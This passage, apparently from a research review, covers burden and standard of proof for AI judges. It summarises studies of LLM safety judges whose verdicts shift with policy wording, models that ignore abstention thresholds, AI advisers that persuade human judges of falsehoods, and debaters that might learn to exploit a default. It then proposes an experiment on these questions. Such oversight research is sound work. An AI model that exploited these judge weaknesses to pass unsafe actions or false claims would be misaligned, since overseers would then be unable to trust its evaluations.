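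The closest test of a changing standard is *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026). Four small commercial models each judged whether 200 records of AI agents' actions were safe or unsafe, under both a strict and a lenient version of a written policy. The strict version prohibited "any violation", for example, while the lenient one prohibited only "clear and significant violations". Switching from strict to lenient changed between 32% and 71% of the verdicts, depending on the model, and nearly all the changes were from unsafe to safe.

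Weng and colleagues also reworded the policies without changing their meaning. This changed up to 9.1% of verdicts, beyond those that changed when they reran the same prompt. They conclude that the judges respond about as strongly to cosmetic changes as to real ones, which seems too harsh given how many more verdicts the real change altered. Still, a designer who compares two standards needs to test several wordings of each, or they could mistake an effect of phrasing for an effect of the standard.

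AI models, at least small ones, do much worse with numerical standards. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, told open models with three to eight billion parameters to answer a question only if their chance of being right was above a stated threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told them to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line included, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

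The models might have been unable to estimate their chance of being right, so Moon showed them an answer, told them the probability that it was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. They only had to compare that probability with the threshold. They averaged about 0.04 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

Larger models respond more to the threshold they are given, but not reliably. Moon cites an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the threshold rose, yet at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9 they would have scored higher by never answering. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instruction and found one that made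 the model abstain every time at a threshold of 100%.

Moon's models followed words and mostly ignored numbers, unlike Kagehiro's mock jurors, who followed numbers and ignored legal definitions. The comparison is loose because the models were answering questions rather than judging arguments. Still, a designer shouldn't assume that an instruction that works on people will work on an AI judge.

### Default verdicts that judges don't use

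A default verdict also requires the judge to recognize that nobody has proved the point. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested this with AI fact-checkers that could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking enough evidence. On 150 claims that human annotators had labeled as conflicting, four recent models chose "supported" or "refuted" between 21% and 48% of the time, despite instructions not to. They did so about as often when the evidence was insufficient.

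When Xu asked two of the models in a fresh conversation whether the evidence pointed both ways, they said yes for about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong in this way. An AI judge told to reject a claim when the evidence is inconclusive may instead decide that the evidence is conclusive. Scottish mock juries had the opposite tendency, since most of those that could acquit with "not proven" did so.

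The choice of model can also set a hidden default standard. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) compares 60 designs for AI judges, which classified answers with an average accuracy of 96.5%. On items where the judges almost all agreed, some designs erred only through false acceptances and others only through false rejections. On ambiguous items, two designs that differed only in the model disagreed 36.5% of the time. Longer, more detailed prompts made the judges stricter, so a designer who adds detail might raise the standard unintentionally.

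A designer can avoid some of these problems by asking the judge for a graded rating and applying the threshold separately, as *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) recommends. Raising the standard then can't increase the number of claims accepted. But the ratings have to be calibrated, and calibration may not carry over to new questions. When Moon calibrated ratings on one set of trivia questions and applied the calibration to another, a separate threshold of 0.75 did worse than just telling the models they could abstain.

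### Both kinds of error in debate experiments

The recent debate experiments kept the judge's standard fixed, but two of them show how the format can have the same effect as changing it. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, before anyone argued, Claude Opus 4.5 tended to reject right answers, while two of the other judges tended to accept wrong ones.

On the logic puzzles, judges who heard a single model defend its answer rejected fewer correct answers and accepted more wrong ones, as they would under a lower standard of proof. Once a critic had spoken, further rounds of argument made almost no difference. In the three pairs of models where debate helped, judges reached the same verdict with or without the rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. If that holds for trained debaters, shifting the burden back and forth over several rounds would rarely change the outcome.

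*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows the same effect in people. Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges with mainstream or skeptical views about COVID-19 to assess claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. The judges answered before and after hearing the AI systems. The published counts can be used to calculate how often judges sided with an AI arguing for the truth and how often they sided with one arguing for a falsehood.

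| | Sided with the truth | Sided with the falsehood | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before consultancy | 62% | 39% | 23 points |
| After consultancy | 84% | 63% | 21 points |
| Before debate | 63% | 37% | 26 points |
| After debate | 70% | 30% | 40 points |

A single adviser gained 22 percentage points when it argued for the truth and 23 when it argued for a falsehood. Consultancy therefore made judges more willing to accept whatever they heard, and the adviser had slightly less reason to be honest than if judges had relied on their existing opinions. Debate increased the advantage of arguing for the truth to 40 points, although 26 of those were there before the debaters said anything.

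The judges in both formats were overconfident, particularly when they gave a confidence above 80%. Carro and colleagues' results suggest that a stricter standard wouldn't have helped much at high confidence, since verdicts with a confidence of at least 75% were right 74% of the time, only slightly less often than those at 85% or above. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's verdicts, confidence-weighted voting and a simple majority vote both improved on the judges' initial answers by 19.4 percentage points.

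Debaters spoke simultaneously in the studies by Carro and colleagues and by Elasky and colleagues, so neither study measured the effect of speaking order. Carro and colleagues chose this format because earlier work had found that judges can favor the second speaker. If Bob always spoke last, this bias would look like a burden of proof on Alice.

### The experiment nobody has run

No published experiment appears to have varied the burden of proof in an AI debate. Irving and colleagues came close in their handwritten-digit experiment, where they varied whether the liar had to name an answer. Weng and colleagues changed a policy's starting point from "unsafe" to "safe", but their judges heard no debate.

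A direct test could start with 1,000 claims that the researchers already know to be true or false, 500 of each. Alice defends each claim, Bob attacks it, and the researchers save the transcripts. Judges then read the same transcripts under different instructions, so any change in the verdicts must come from the instructions or from chance.

The instructions should vary the burden and the standard together, because the effect of one depends on the other. If Alice has to prove her claim to a standard of 75%, the judge should accept it only when its probability is above 75%. If Bob has to disprove it to the same standard, the judge should reject it only when its probability is below 25%. The last column of the table uses the earlier example of 200 claims at each of five probabilities.

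| Standard | Burden on Alice: accept if | Burden on Bob: accept if | Verdicts that should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | p > 0.5 | p ≥ 0.5 | 200 |
| 75% | p > 0.75 | p ≥ 0.25 | 600 |
| 95% | p > 0.95 | p ≥ 0.05 | 1,000 |

A judge who follows the rules should react more strongly to a change of burden when the standard is high. When the standard is 50%, moving the burden should change only the verdicts on ties. If it also changes verdicts on claims that the judge separately rated 90% likely to be true, the judge has treated the change of burden as a change of standard.

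As controls, the researchers should reword each instruction, reverse the order of the speeches, and include a version where the judge gives only a probability and a program applies the rule. They should also shorten some of the transcripts. *PROSE* (2026), which tests AI models on criminal charges, compares cases missing unimportant details with cases missing the decisive evidence. A judge who follows the burden should return the default verdict only when the decisive evidence is missing. With 500 false claims, the researchers could measure a false acceptance rate of around 30% to within about four percentage points.

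They would also need a judge that is more accurate after reading a debate. In Carro and colleagues' tests, reading debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered the much smaller Gemma 3 4B's accuracy from 72% to 47.5%.

In the second half of the experiment, the researchers would train one group of debaters under each rule, starting from the same model and using the same judge, questions and amount of training. They would repeat each run a few times, since a single run might turn out unusually well or badly. The trained debaters would then argue about new questions, including some where Alice can build an obfuscated argument.

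Judges should decide every group's debates under every rule, because training may just make debaters more persuasive. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), AI prosecutors argued against AI defense lawyers before 20 AI judges. The stronger advocate won 58% to 71% of cases on average, according to Legal Futures. Suppose Alice wins with more false claims after training with the burden on Bob. She has become more persuasive if she wins with just as many when the burden is on her, but she has learned to exploit the default if her advantage disappears.

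The main result would be the gap between the acceptance rates for true and false claims under each rule, before and after training. The researchers should also count unanswered objections and measure argument length, to see whether a default in Alice's favor teaches her to make arguments that are hard to follow, and whether a default in Bob's favor teaches him to deny everything.

People could judge the untrained debates. Rahman and colleagues' sessions took about 11 minutes each, so judging 1,000 claims under each of the six combinations of burden and standard would take about 1,100 hours. Training needs far more verdicts, so an AI judge would probably have to supply most of them, with people checking a sample.
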